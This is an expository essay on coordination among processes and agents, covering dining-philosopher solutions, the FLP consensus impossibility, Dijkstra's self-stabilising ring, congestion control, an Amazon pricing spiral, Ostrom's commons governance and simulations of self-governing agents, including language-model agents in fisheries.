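Chandy and Misra wanted to avoid permanent favourites while giving every philosopher the same rules. In their scheme each fork is either clean or dirty. Eating with a fork makes it dirty. A philosopher who is not eating must give up a dirty fork when a neighbour asks for it, and cleans it before sending it, but may keep a clean one until after the next meal. These rules determine who has precedence in each pair of neighbours: whoever holds their shared fork if it is clean, and the other one if it is dirty. (If the fork is on its way between them, precedence belongs to whoever is about to receive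 it.)

All the forks start dirty, and their placement determines who has precedence. Suppose philosopher 0 begins with both forks, philosophers 1, 2 and 3 each begin with the fork on their right, and philosopher 4 has none. Philosopher 4 then has precedence over both neighbours, 3 has precedence over 2, 2 over 1, and 1 over 0. If all five are hungry, 4 asks for two dirty forks, gets them and eats. Both forks are now dirty again, so 4 must yield to 3 and 0. Next 3 can eat, then 2, and so on.

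This cannot produce a circle of precedence, because a philosopher who has just eaten ranks below both neighbours, and everyone in a circle must rank above someone. It also means everyone eventually eats. A hungry philosopher with nobody above them gets both forks, and anyone lower down waits only for those above them, who will eat and then yield.

The same rules can deadlock if each philosopher begins with one dirty fork on the left. All five ask for the fork on their right and give up the one on their left. Each now holds a clean right-hand fork, which the rules allow them to keep, and waits for ever for the left one. The rules therefore need an uneven starting position, which whoever sets the table has to provide. In an earlier report, *Preserving Asymmetry by Symmetric Processes and Distributed Fair Conflict Resolution* (1983), Chandy and Misra described their aim as "short-term asymmetry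 and long-term symmetry".

Another option is a central arbiter. Dijkstra's solution keeps a shared record of who is thinking, hungry or eating, which only one philosopher at a time may read or change. A hungry philosopher may eat only if neither neighbour is eating, and one who finishes checks whether either neighbour can now start. This prevents deadlock, but Dijkstra pointed out that two philosophers can still starve the one between them by timing their meals so that at least one is always eating. Later in the same text, he proposed moving shared records of this kind into a separate process, a "secretary", which the others have to call on.

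An arbiter can also be as simple as a counter. The programs in Loyola Marymount University's *Dining Philosophers* use one to let at most four of the five philosophers sit down at once. A circle of waiting would need all five, so at least one of the four can always eat.

An arbiter works because it handles requests one at a time, so their order of arrival is enough to distinguish the philosophers. But if the arbiter stops, so do all the philosophers. St. Olaf College's *Solutions to the Dining Philosopher problem* warns that the arbiter can also become a bottleneck when there are many processes.

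### Tossing coins

In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, the philosophers stay identical but make random choices. A hungry philosopher tosses a coin to pick a side, waits for the fork on that side, takes it, and checks whether the other fork is free. If it is, the philosopher eats. Otherwise the philosopher puts the first fork down and tosses again.

If five philosophers toss coins at the same moment, the chance that they all pick the same side is 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16. Whenever their choices differ, at least one philosopher who picked left has a right-hand neighbour who picked right. These two start with their outer forks and leave the one between them for last, so one of them has a good chance of getting it. Lehmann and Rabin showed that, as long as both keep picking up forks, the chance that at least one of them eats within about two more tosses is at least ½. A deadlock would require an endless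 run of such chances to fail, which has probability zero.

The result holds even if an opponent who sees every past coin toss, but no future ones, chooses the order of turns. The proof was difficult, and Lehmann and Rabin wrote that it followed a series of incorrect proofs and was "hopefully correct".

Their result applies to the table as a whole and does not protect any particular philosopher. An opponent who controls the schedule can, with probability one, starve all but one philosopher. Lehmann and Rabin therefore added a courtesy rule: a philosopher may not take a fork if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and has not eaten since the philosopher's own last meal. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eats with probability one. Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* that the coin-tossing methods can fail when forks and philosophers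 are not arranged as they are at a round table, and proposed giving the forks random priorities instead.

In DPBench, the experiments with language models described earlier, Hasan and BusiReddyGari included a baseline that picked permitted actions at random. When everyone acted at once, it deadlocked in 13% of runs. All five language models deadlocked more often, although the difference between the baseline and the best model was within sampling error. The Gemini agents had deadlocked most often, but telling them to randomly vary when they reached for a fork prevented deadlock in all 20 runs. However, they ate well under half as many meals as when they followed a fixed order, presumably because much of the random waiting was unnecessary.

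### Agreement when one process may crash

Even processes with different names and different programs may be unable to agree if one of them might crash. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson studied this problem in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). They had in mind databases spread over several machines, which must either all record a transaction or all discard it. In their simplified version, each process starts with a 0 or a 1, and all processes that reach a decision must choose the same value. Both values must be possible results, which rules out always choosing 0.

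The proof assumes that the processes are deterministic and that every message eventually arrives, intact and exactly once. Messages can take any length of time, and processes can run at any speed. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time limits. At most one of them may stop permanently without warning, and the others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is only slow. Under these assumptions, any protocol that never lets two processes decide differently has at least one possible run in which no process ever decides.

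The proof is about situations in which the result is still open ("bivalent", as Fischer and colleagues call it), meaning that both 0 and 1 remain possible. It first shows that at least one starting situation is open. Suppose instead that the starting values always settled the result. Changing one process's value at a time could then turn a start that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1, and at some point a change to a single process, *p*, would flip the result. But *p* might crash before doing anything. The others would then have to decide without knowing its value, so they would decide the same way in both cases, which contradicts the claim that changing *p*'s value flips the result.

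The harder part is to show that an open situation can always stay open. Suppose a message is waiting for some process *p*. Fischer and colleagues show that *p* can receive it, perhaps after some other steps, with the result still open. Otherwise there would be a single step such that delivering the message before it leads to one result and delivering the message after it leads to the other. If another process takes that step, the order cannot matter, because the two events do not affect each other. If *p* takes the step, then *p* might stop just beforehand, and the others would have to decide without it. But if *p* was only slow, it could resume and still bring about either result, including the one they had decided against. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such step can exist.

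An unlucky schedule can repeat this forever, so the processes never reach a decision even though each one gets its turns and every message is delivered. The possibility of a crash is enough to cause this, even if no process crashes, because processes cannot safely wait for one that is slow.

Fischer and colleagues noted that the theorem does not rule out agreement between computers in practice. They suggested either making more realistic assumptions about timing or requiring a decision only with probability one. They also gave a protocol that always works if more than half of the processes are alive at the start and none dies during the run.

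### Do people escape these theorems?

Neither proof depends on the processes being machines, so people could fail in the same way. Suppose that human behaviour is deterministic and that five exact copies of one person sit at the table, with the same memories and in the same mood. If they act in step and may not speak, they will reach for their left forks together and put them down together. Letting them speak would not be enough, because they would all say "you go first" at the same moment, hear the same thing from their neighbours, and give the same reply.

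Real people are not exact copies. One of them is hungrier or half a second quicker, and that is often enough to break the deadlock. They also share a lot of context, such as a custom that guests eat first, which favours one of them without any discussion. Training can give automated agents conventions too. If all this fails, people can communicate in ways the problem did not include, by pointing at somebody or calling a waiter over to decide.

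People deal with the possible crash in a similar way, though some committees never reach a decision. A committee that has heard nothing from a member by Friday, for example, may go ahead without them. Such a deadline requires a clock, which Fischer and colleagues' assumptions rule out. It is also risky, because the member may only have been slow and may have already acted on a different understanding.

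Engineers can give programs all of these advantages. Identity numbers make processes different, an agreed order for picking up forks is a sort of custom, and time limits and arbiters are common. So the theorems apply to people too. But people can notice during the meal that something is missing and supply it themselves, while the philosophers depend on a designer to have supplied it beforehand.

People can lose much of this advantage when somebody else controls the channels. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people online and placed them in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each position had to end up a different colour from every position connected to it. Players chose from three colours and could change at any time, but saw only their own and their neighbours' colours. They had five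 minutes and were paid more the sooner the whole network was free of clashes.

The difficulty is easier to see in a smaller case, with four people in a row and only two colours. Suppose they have chosen red, blue, blue, red. The two in the middle clash, but if either of them switches to red, they will clash with the person at the end instead. Nobody can reduce their own clashes by changing, so someone has to make a change that doesn't seem to help. If the second person switches to red, the first can then switch to blue, which solves the row.

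Thirty sessions had only human players, and 20 of these groups solved the problem in time. In most of the other sessions, three simple programs, or bots, replaced three of the people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour that was least common among its neighbours. Some bots always did this, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots had the most connected positions, the least connected ones, or random ones. This made nine combinations, with 20 sessions each.

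| | Humans only | With three well-connected bots, 10% random |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions solved within five minutes | 20 of 30 | 17 of 20 |
| Median time to solve | 232.4 seconds | 103.1 seconds |

Of the nine combinations, only this one differed significantly from the human groups (*p* = 0.015). With nine comparisons, one *p*-value that low could be due to chance, and a strict correction would require a value below about 0.006. However, an overall test had already found differences among the conditions (*p* = 0.024). When Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more sessions with the same kind of bots and told the players which positions were bots, the groups took about as long as before. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

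The bots' effect on the people around them makes the finding more convincing. Bots that never acted at random reduced the number of clashes, but they also made the human players less inclined to experiment, so clashes that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots that acted at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. When bots acted at random 10% of the time, there were fewer clashes and those that nobody could resolve alone ended sooner, even between people who were not connected to any bot. Players were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

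Shirado and Christakis also tried fixing the same three well-connected positions at colours taken from a known solution, which requires knowing the whole network in advance. This worked no better than using the 10% bots, which saw only their neighbours. The bots learned nothing during the game and could not change its rules. The people could learn, but the experimenters had given them no way to talk to each other or appoint someone to direct them.

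## Self-organisation from fixed rules

Some of Shirado and Christakis's bots seem to have helped the people around them, although the bots' rule never changed. A group can also organise itself even if no member can change the rule it follows.

### Organisation without a command from outside

*Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) defines self-organisation as whatever enables a system to change its organisation "without explicit external command during its execution time". By this definition, a system can self-organise even if a designer wrote all its rules beforehand, as long as nobody tells it how to rearrange itself while it is running.

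Self-organisation is called strong if there is no central control at all, and weak if something inside the system directs the rest. Termites are an example of the weak form. The queen gives off a pheromone, a chemical signal that gets fainter with distance, and the workers use it to build their arches at an equal distance from her. A team of language-model agents in which a lead agent hands out the tasks could be self-organising only in the weak sense.

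*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes self-organisation from emergence, a term people often use for the same thing. Emergence occurs when parts interact to produce a coherent pattern that none of them represents. For example, no driver in a traffic jam has a plan of the jam, and it can persist while every car in it is replaced by another. Self-organisation is a process in which a system acquires structure without outside control and maintains it as conditions change.

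Self-organisation and emergence can each occur without the other. If several agents elect a coordinator, which then directs them by an explicit plan, they have organised themselves, but the result is not emergent because one of them had the plan. The volume of a gas in a steady state emerges from the attraction and repulsion between its particles, but the gas is not organising itself because it is not becoming more ordered. De Wolf and Holvoet also warn against reading too much into emergence, because the behaviour of the whole is already implicit in the behaviour of the parts, provided the parts are studied in their surroundings and not in isolation.

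Neither definition requires the members to revise their rules. De Wolf and Holvoet quote a survey in which a system does a different task because its environment has changed, "without any change in the behavioural characteristics of its constituents". In such a group, the members' positions, turns or shares change while the rules that produce them stay the same. Changing the rules themselves is a separate ability, called self-governance.

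### Traces in the environment

Ants can coordinate without meeting. They leave pheromone on the ground as they walk between the nest and a food source, and they tend to follow whichever trail is strongest. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through traces that others later respond to.

Suppose there are two routes to the food, one taking a minute each way and the other two minutes. Twenty ants set out, and with no trail to follow, ten take each route. Each ant leaves one unit of pheromone per crossing. After two minutes, the short route has 20 units because its ants have gone to the food and back. The long route has 10 because its ants have only just reached the food. If the next ant chooses in proportion to the pheromone, it takes the short route with probability ⅔, and each ant that does so adds more pheromone to that route.

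No ant has compared the two routes. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues point out that the shortest path exists as such only for an observer watching where the ants and the pheromone are.

This kind of reinforcement is called positive feedback. With positive feedback alone, ants would keep following an old trail after the food had gone. De Wolf and Holvoet argue that a system can break out of such a pattern only through negative feedback, which counteracts it. Evaporation provides the negative feedback in ant trails. If a trail loses half its strength every ten minutes and no ant renews it, less than 2% is left after an hour.

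The trail serves as a memory outside the ants. In the notation used earlier for MENACE, an ant's action can change because its observation *o* has changed, even if its own memory *m* is empty. Someone who counts the trail as part of the colony could say that the colony has learned where the food is. Some language-model agents coordinate through a shared store that works in a similar way. When these agents respond endlessly to each other's entries, the store has positive feedback but nothing that corresponds to evaporation.

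### A ring that recovers from any state

An ant trail usually works well enough, but nobody can guarantee that the ants will find the best route. Dijkstra found fixed rules that guarantee recovery from a wrong state. In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control* (1974), he considered machines that have to take turns, for example because only one may use a printer at a time. The machine whose turn it is has the "privilege", which later writers usually call the token. In the earlier designs Dijkstra knew of, an error that put the system into a wrong state could leave it there for ever. He called a system self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a correct state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in and whatever order the machines move in.

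In his simplest solution, the machines are numbered from 0 to *N* and stand in a ring. Each stores a value from 0 to *K* − 1, where *K* is greater than *N*, and can read the value of the machine on its left. (Machine *N* is on the left of machine 0.) There are two rules:

- Machine 0 has the privilege when its value is the same as its left-hand neighbour's. Its move is to add 1 to its value, going back to 0 after *K* − 1.
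- Any other machine has the privilege when its value differs from its left-hand neighbour's. Its move is to copy that neighbour's value.

The ring is in a correct state when exactly one machine has the privilege. The following run, with four machines and four possible values, starts with three machines privileged.

| Move | Values of machines 0, 1, 2, 3 | Privileged machines |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
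| Machine 3 copies | 2, 0, 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Machine 2 copies | 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Machine 1 copies | 2, 2, 0, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Machine 2 copies | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Machine 3 copies | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |

From the fourth move onwards there is one privilege, and it travels round the ring. Dijkstra left the proof out of the published paper, though he had written one in *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (1973). The argument below is closer to Hoepman's shorter one in *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K = N* (1999).

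1. At least one machine always has the privilege. If machines 1 to *N* all lack it, each has the same value as the machine on its left. All the values are then equal, which gives machine 0 the privilege.
2. The number of privileges never goes up. A machine that moves loses its own privilege, and the only machine that can gain one as a result is its right-hand neighbour.
3. Machine 0 keeps getting to move. As long as it stays still, the others can only copy, so its value spreads round the ring until machine *N* has it too.
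4. When machine 0 is about to move, it has the same value as machine *N*. The *N* + 1 machines therefore have at most *N* different values between them, and since *K* is greater than *N*, at least one value is missing from the ring. Only machine 0 can introduce it, because the others only copy. Machine 0 counts upwards, so sooner or later it does.
5. Machine 0 then has a value that no other machine has, and it cannot move again until machine *N* has the same one. The value can get there only by passing through every machine in between. By that time all the values are equal and only machine 0 is privileged. By the second step, there can never again be more than one privilege.

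Hoepman showed that the ring also recovers when *K* equals *N*, as long as there are at least three machines.

Dijkstra wrote in the 1973 manuscript that he had spent many months unsure whether to look for a solution or for a proof that there was none. His crucial observation was that the machines cannot in general all be identical, for much the same reason as with Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers. Suppose four identical machines stand in a ring, each starts in the same state as the one opposite, and opposite machines always move one after the other. Then whenever one machine has a privilege, the one opposite has one too. The same argument works for any number of machines that is not prime. Making one machine different from the others is enough to prevent this.

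Each machine compares two values without checking the ring as a whole, and the ring recovers without anything having detected an error. During recovery, two machines may be privileged at once, so two documents could still get mixed up in the printer. The ring is also guaranteed to recover only from wrong values. If one machine stops for good, new values no longer get past it, and the other machines have no rule for closing the gap. Even so, Dijkstra had heard that somebody put the method to practical use within weeks of its discovery, to connect two computers that shared resources.

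### Sharing a network link

Computers that share a network link have to settle how much data each of them sends. If they send too much between them, a queue builds up at the link, and when the queue is full the link drops packets. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) studied senders that receive only one bit of information, which indicates whether the link is overloaded. A sender does not learn the link's capacity, the other senders' rates or even how many others there are.

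Chiu and Jain recommended a rule called additive increase and multiplicative decrease. While the link is not overloaded, each sender adds a fixed amount to its rate. When the link is overloaded, each sender multiplies its rate by a fixed fraction. Suppose the link's capacity is 12, sender A starts at a rate of 2 and sender B at 8, the fixed amount is 1, and both senders halve their rates when the total exceeds 12.

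| | A | B | Total | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 0.74 |
| After two increases | 4 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0.84 |
| After halving | 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.84 |
| After three increases | 5 | 8 | 13 | 3 | 0.95 |
| After halving | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| After three increases | 5.5 | 7 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two senders' rates stays the same when both add 1, and halves when both halve their rates, because B's rate drops by more than A's. Neither step widens the gap, so it falls from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and on towards zero.

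The last column shows the index that Chiu and Jain use, (Σ*x*ᵢ)² / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ²), where *x*ᵢ is the rate of sender *i* and *n* is the number of senders. It equals 1 when all the rates are equal and 1/*n* when one sender is transmitting and all the other rates are zero. It depends only on the ratio between the rates, so it rises during the increases and stays the same when both senders halve their rates.

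Other rules that look just as reasonable do not have this effect. If both senders subtracted 3 instead of halving, they would go from 4 and 10 to 1 and 7, climb back in three steps, and repeat the cycle forever, always 6 apart. If they increased by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, B would always send four times as much as A. Chiu and Jain proved that, among linear rules that use only the one bit, the decrease must be purely multiplicative and the increase must include a fixed amount.

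Equalising the senders this way leaves some of the link's capacity unused. Once their rates are equal, each climbs from about 3 to about 6 and then drops back, so on average about a quarter of the link is idle. Smaller cuts would waste less capacity, but each would close less of the gap between senders. Chiu and Jain also assumed that all senders get the same signal and react in step, and they warned that convergence is not guaranteed if some get it much later than others.

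The equal division comes from the senders' rule, because the overload signal is the same for every sender and contains no information about how much each should have. One could still object that the signal is a command from outside, so the senders are not organising themselves. That depends on whether the link counts as part of the system.

### When the senders follow different rules

The equal division also depends on everyone using the same rule. Suppose A still halves its rate when the link is overloaded, but B cuts its rate by only a quarter. From the same start, their rates fall from 4 and 10 to 2 and 7.5, then rise to 4 and 9.5. After enough rounds, A moves between 2 and 4 while B moves between about 6 and 8. B permanently keeps more than twice as much of the link as A, and A's rule has no step for responding to this.

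Something similar happens on the real Internet, where newer rules have largely replaced the classic one. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, by Xu, Ha and colleagues, describes the current default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems. CUBIC replaces the fixed step with a cubic curve and sends 30% less after a loss. Its main rival, Google's BBR, estimates the link's capacity and a packet's shortest round-trip time instead of relying on losses.

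In *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025) ran ten senders on an emulated link in every mixture of CUBIC and the first version of BBR. The BBR senders always took more than their share, especially when there were few of them. When they made up half the senders or fewer, the rates also kept swinging up and down.

They traced the swings to how the two rules interact. About every ten seconds, BBR almost stops sending for a fifth of a second to let the queue empty and measure the shortest travel time. CUBIC does not stop. If CUBIC has a lot of data in transit just then, the queue does not empty, and BBR's measurement comes out too high (by about 34% in one example). BBR then keeps more data in transit, which causes losses and makes CUBIC send less. This lets the queue empty at a later pause, so BBR measures correctly and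 keeps less data in transit, and CUBIC sends more until it distorts the measurement again. Each rule works as its designers intended, and neither would produce this kind of swing alone.

Which rule gets the larger share of a link can depend on equipment that neither sender controls. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* that the first version of BBR took more than its fair share from a single competitor when the link could hold only a short queue, and less when it could hold a very long one. They also confirmed an older model in which BBR takes much the same share however many CUBIC senders it faces, because nothing in its procedure estimates their number. The third version, from 2023, came close to a fair share with short queues but still got less than CUBIC with long ones.

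Engineers made these improvements, and a sender using CUBIC keeps following it even when it is losing capacity to BBR senders. Duke and Fairhurst's *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* sets out how the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, assesses a new rule. The assessment must include tests against the existing standard rules, because a rule that works well when every sender uses it may harm senders that use other rules. However, the Task Force cannot stop anyone from using a rule it has not assessed, and both CUBIC and BBR were in wide use before it had reviewed them.

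### The $23 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper priced at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the prices every day and working out the rules that set them.

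Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. If bordeebook's price is *p* at the start of a cycle, then at the end it is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × *p* ≈ 1.2684*p*.

The price therefore grew by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. After *n* cycles it had grown by a factor of 1.2684ⁿ. Eisen saw bordeebook's price at $3,536,675.57, and eight cycles later, on 18 April, it peaked at $23,698,655.93.

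Each rule makes some sense by itself. By charging slightly less than the competition, profnath would have the cheapest new copy. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy and resell it, relying on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer at a price high enough to cover the purchase. Together, however, the rules make prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. If bordeebook had added only a tenth of one per cent, the product would have been about 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero.

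Like the sharing of the link, this was an orderly pattern that nobody had planned, and Eisen could predict each new price to about five significant digits. But the senders' rule includes a signal that depends on their combined effect, and they cut back when it arrives. Each seller's rule, as Eisen reconstructed it, had the other seller's price as its only input. Nothing in that number indicated that used copies cost $35.54, that nobody was buying, or that no textbook is worth a million dollars. Neither program could therefore register that the joint result was absurd, and each went on doing exactly what its rule required. (Pricing programs can also keep prices high at a profit, but that needs customers who are willing to pay.)

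Eisen remarked that neither rule had a "sanity check". A maximum price of, say, $200 would have stopped the climb early, but it would have been another fixed rule that somebody had to think of beforehand, and both sellers would have stayed at or near the maximum.

People stopped the spiral. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, which Eisen took to mean that somebody had noticed. Fortune (2020) also attributed the end of the spiral to a person noticing. Bordeebook's rule had not changed, so its price soon fell too, to $134.97, which is again 1.27059 times profnath's. If profnath's old rule had also resumed, the two programs would have brought the price back to $23 million in about seven weeks.

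## Groups that change their own rules

Neither of the programs that priced *The Making of a Fly* could change its own rule. A group governs itself if its members choose and amend the rules they coordinate by. Some human communities have long done this, and researchers have tried to give software the same ability.

### Prisoners and herders

In a standard model of a shared pasture, two herders use a meadow that can feed *L* animals for a season. Each can graze *L*/2 animals, or as many as he can sell at a profit. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as the one over cleaning the tools, so both herders overgraze and earn nothing.

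In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) accepted this reasoning but objected to how people used it. To give the analysis a fixed starting point, an analyst assumes that the herders cannot change the game. Policymakers then mistake this assumption for a fact about real herders, and conclude that only the state or private ownership can save the meadow. The prisoners in the original story cannot change the game, because they are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms, but herders can meet, agree on a limit and fine anyone who exceeds it.

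A group that can make its own rules may still not do so. Ostrom also discusses the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people have little reason to help provide a benefit if nobody can exclude them from it. A good rule is such a benefit. Every herder gains from a grazing limit, including those who did not help negotiate it, so a group could fail to make rules for the same reason that it overgrazes. Ostrom's evidence shows that ruin is far from inevitable, but Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, say that her research does not refute the pessimistic models, because under some conditions people do behave as the models predict.

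### One fishery, three levels of rules

From about 1960, as their numbers grew, net fishermen in Alanya, on the southern coast of Turkey, crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. They worked out a remedy over about 15 years. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* (2025) describes how it worked in the late 1970s, when there were about 100 fishermen and 45 small boats.

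Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules, and Alanya has all of them. Operational rules govern everyday use of the resource, which in Alanya means who fishes where each day. The fishermen draw lots for their first sites in September, and each then moves one site east every day. In January, when the fish start migrating back east, the fishermen switch to moving one site west each day. This gives everyone a turn at the best sites. In 1983 there were 37 boats and only 34 sites, so three boats at a time had to sit out. If the turns to sit out rotated in the same way as the sites, each boat missed three days in every 37.

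Each day, the good sites pass from one fisherman to the next under a fixed rule, as the privilege does in Dijkstra's ring.

Collective-choice rules govern how people choose operational rules. Every September the fishermen meet in a coffee house, where a master fisherman lists everyone who wants to take part and all the named sites. Those present decide whether to accept the list of sites and the order of rotation. This lets them adjust the system each year. By 1985 the list had grown to 37 sites for 40 boats.

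Constitutional rules determine who may take part in such decisions, and by what procedure. In Alanya, some of these rules are local custom. Anyone who endorses the year's agreement counts as one of the "community of fishermen", although only about half the fishermen belong to the official cooperative. But the authority to make an agreement comes from a national law, the Aquatic Resources Act, which gives cooperatives jurisdiction over "local arrangements", a phrase the fishermen interpret loosely. They leave a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes, but it is not legally binding, and they enforce it by social pressure and sometimes threats of violence.

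The fishermen thus control the first two levels but only part of the third. For example, they can informally agree to add a fishing site, but they cannot amend the Act.

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis summarise Ostrom's explanation of why the levels are useful. When people change a rule at one level, they treat the rules above it as fixed for the time being, and changing those higher rules is harder and takes more resources. This helps everyone form stable expectations. A fisherman in Alanya, for example, can plan his autumn expecting the rotation to still be running in November.

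Ostrom also identified eight principles that communities with long-lasting institutions tended to follow. Three matter most for the attempt to put self-governance into software: it must be clear who may use the resource, the rules for using it must suit local conditions, and the people affected by the rules must be able to help change them.

### Putting the principles into software

Pitt and colleagues had in mind systems such as vehicle networks and electricity grids, in which programs with different owners share a limited resource. These systems have no central controller, and their designers have to expect some programs to break the rules, by accident or on purpose. Pitt and colleagues wrote six of the eight principles in the event calculus, a logical language for working out which facts hold after a series of events.

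Some of these facts are physical, such as the number of units in a shared pool. Others, such as the method for sharing out the pool, are institutional, which means they are true only because the group's rules make them so. An agent can change an institutional fact only if the rules give it the power to, usually because of a role it holds. For example, a non-member's request for resources has no effect, although the non-member may be physically able to take some anyway.

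Suppose the group shares out the pool by queue, so agents at the front get what they ask for until the pool runs out. The agent acting as head opens a ballot on the method, and two members vote for rationing, which limits each agent to a set amount. The head closes the ballot and, as the rules require, declares the result that the votes support. Rationing takes effect as soon as the head declares it.

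The rules are nested, as Ostrom's are. An operational rule turns requests into allocations using the current method, and a collective-choice rule selects that method by a vote. Another rule can select how those votes are counted, but it also uses a vote, which needs its own counting method. Pitt and colleagues ended this regress by fixing the last counting method themselves. They also fixed who was head and wrote no constitutional rules.

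### Members who vote against an authority that waits

They then ran a simulation with 120 agents, 100 of them members, and a pool that could hold 10,000 units. The pool's refill rate switched between low, moderate and high every 50 steps. A trial ended early if the agents overdrew the pool or if no members were left. They ran 100 trials for each setting. In the first set, every member obeyed the rules, but half of the 20 outsiders took resources without permission.

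| Principles in force | Result | Units the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Strict boundary checks only | Pools ran out at about step 140 | 597,000 |
| Loose boundary checks; an outside authority sets the sharing method | Pools ran out at about step 140 | 602,000 |
| Strict boundary checks; an outside authority sets the sharing method | A fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long | 780,000 |
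| Strict boundary checks; members vote on the sharing method | All pools lasted to the end | 1,993,000 |

The theoretical maximum was about 2,002,000 units, so the voting groups wasted almost nothing. This might suggest that agents do better when they govern themselves than when others govern them.

The details make this less convincing. The members could choose only between the queue and rationing, using a fixed formula. Each one weighed the level of the pool against its own "greed" and voted for the queue if the pool seemed plentiful, which typically meant more than three quarters full, and for rationing otherwise. The outside authority followed the same process, except that it reviewed the method every 50 steps, while the members voted at every step.

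Fifty steps was a long time in this simulation, because even a full pool would be empty in about ten steps when the refill rate was low. The 100 members each asked for an average of 50 units in 90% of steps, or about 4,500 units a step in total, while at most 3,500 units came in. An authority that checked the pool while it was still full would choose the queue, and would not check again until long after the pool was empty.

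Pitt and colleagues say that the outside authority did worse because it could not respond quickly. Separating the effect of speed from that of self-governance would require an authority that reviewed the method at every step, or members who voted only once every 50 steps. Without such a comparison, the result is better evidence that timely choice helps than that choice by the members does. A single line of code that selected the queue above 7,500 units and rationing below it would probably have done about as well as the vote, even though it could not change its own rules.

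Local choice can still be useful outside the simulation. In Alanya, people learn the names and positions of the fishing sites by working on the boats, so an official in the capital would draw up a worse list however often he revised it. The simulation leaves out this important advantage of self-governance, because the simulated authority had no such handicap. It also leaves out an important drawback, because real meetings take time and goodwill, while the simulated members voted without using either.

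### When members cheat

In the second set of trials, half the members were prone to take up to 20% more than their allocation, and some others took the wrong amount by mistake. Voting was no longer enough to sustain the pools, and four fifths of them ran out before step 140. The rest lasted little more than 300 steps.

Pitt and colleagues then added more of Ostrom's principles, one at a time. When a monitor reported offenders and the groups expelled them for a first offence, very few pools ran out. But the groups expelled far more than the 50 members who were inclined to cheat, because honest members also made mistakes. With graduated penalties, which began with a short suspension, no pools ran out and many more members stayed. A right of appeal kept even more members in, but a few pools ran out early because some deliberate offenders won their appeals and had less reason to reform.

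However, monitoring one member used 50 units, so monitoring ten members at every step used 500, about a ninth of what all the members together asked for. Another set of trials, with no accidental errors, compared different amounts of monitoring.

| Members checked at each step | All members honest | Half of members inclined to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| None | No pools ran out | All ran out before step 160 |
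| 1% | Very few ran out | Almost 95% ran out before step 175, the rest before step 410 |
| 10% | All ran out before step 150 | 30% ran out before step 175, none later |

Heavy monitoring ruined every honest group but saved most of the dishonest ones. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring institutions of this kind. That seems too strong even for their own simulation, since the honest groups lasted without any monitoring of members.

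The simulated members could vote on the sharing method, which affected how long an honest group lasted, but the experimenters chose the level of monitoring, the setting that mattered most when members cheated. A group that could tell how honest its members were would want to set that level itself.

### Agents that write their own laws

Language-model agents can write new rules, not just choose between two given ones. In the GovSim simulation, such agents share a fishery and must limit their catches to keep it from collapsing. Experimenters in follow-up studies added leaders, penalties or contracts, but still chose the institution or set its limits themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) presents a version in which the agents write the laws as short computer programs.

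Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. If the stock is *S*, their total catch is *H* and the lake can hold *C*, the stock in the next round is the smaller of *C* and 2(*S* − *H*). If the lake can hold 100 and is full, the agents can catch 50, and the 50 left will double to 100 by the next round. The largest catch they can sustain is therefore half the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round, or 35 for all five. An agent that falls short uses its savings, and if those are not enough, it starves and cannot return.

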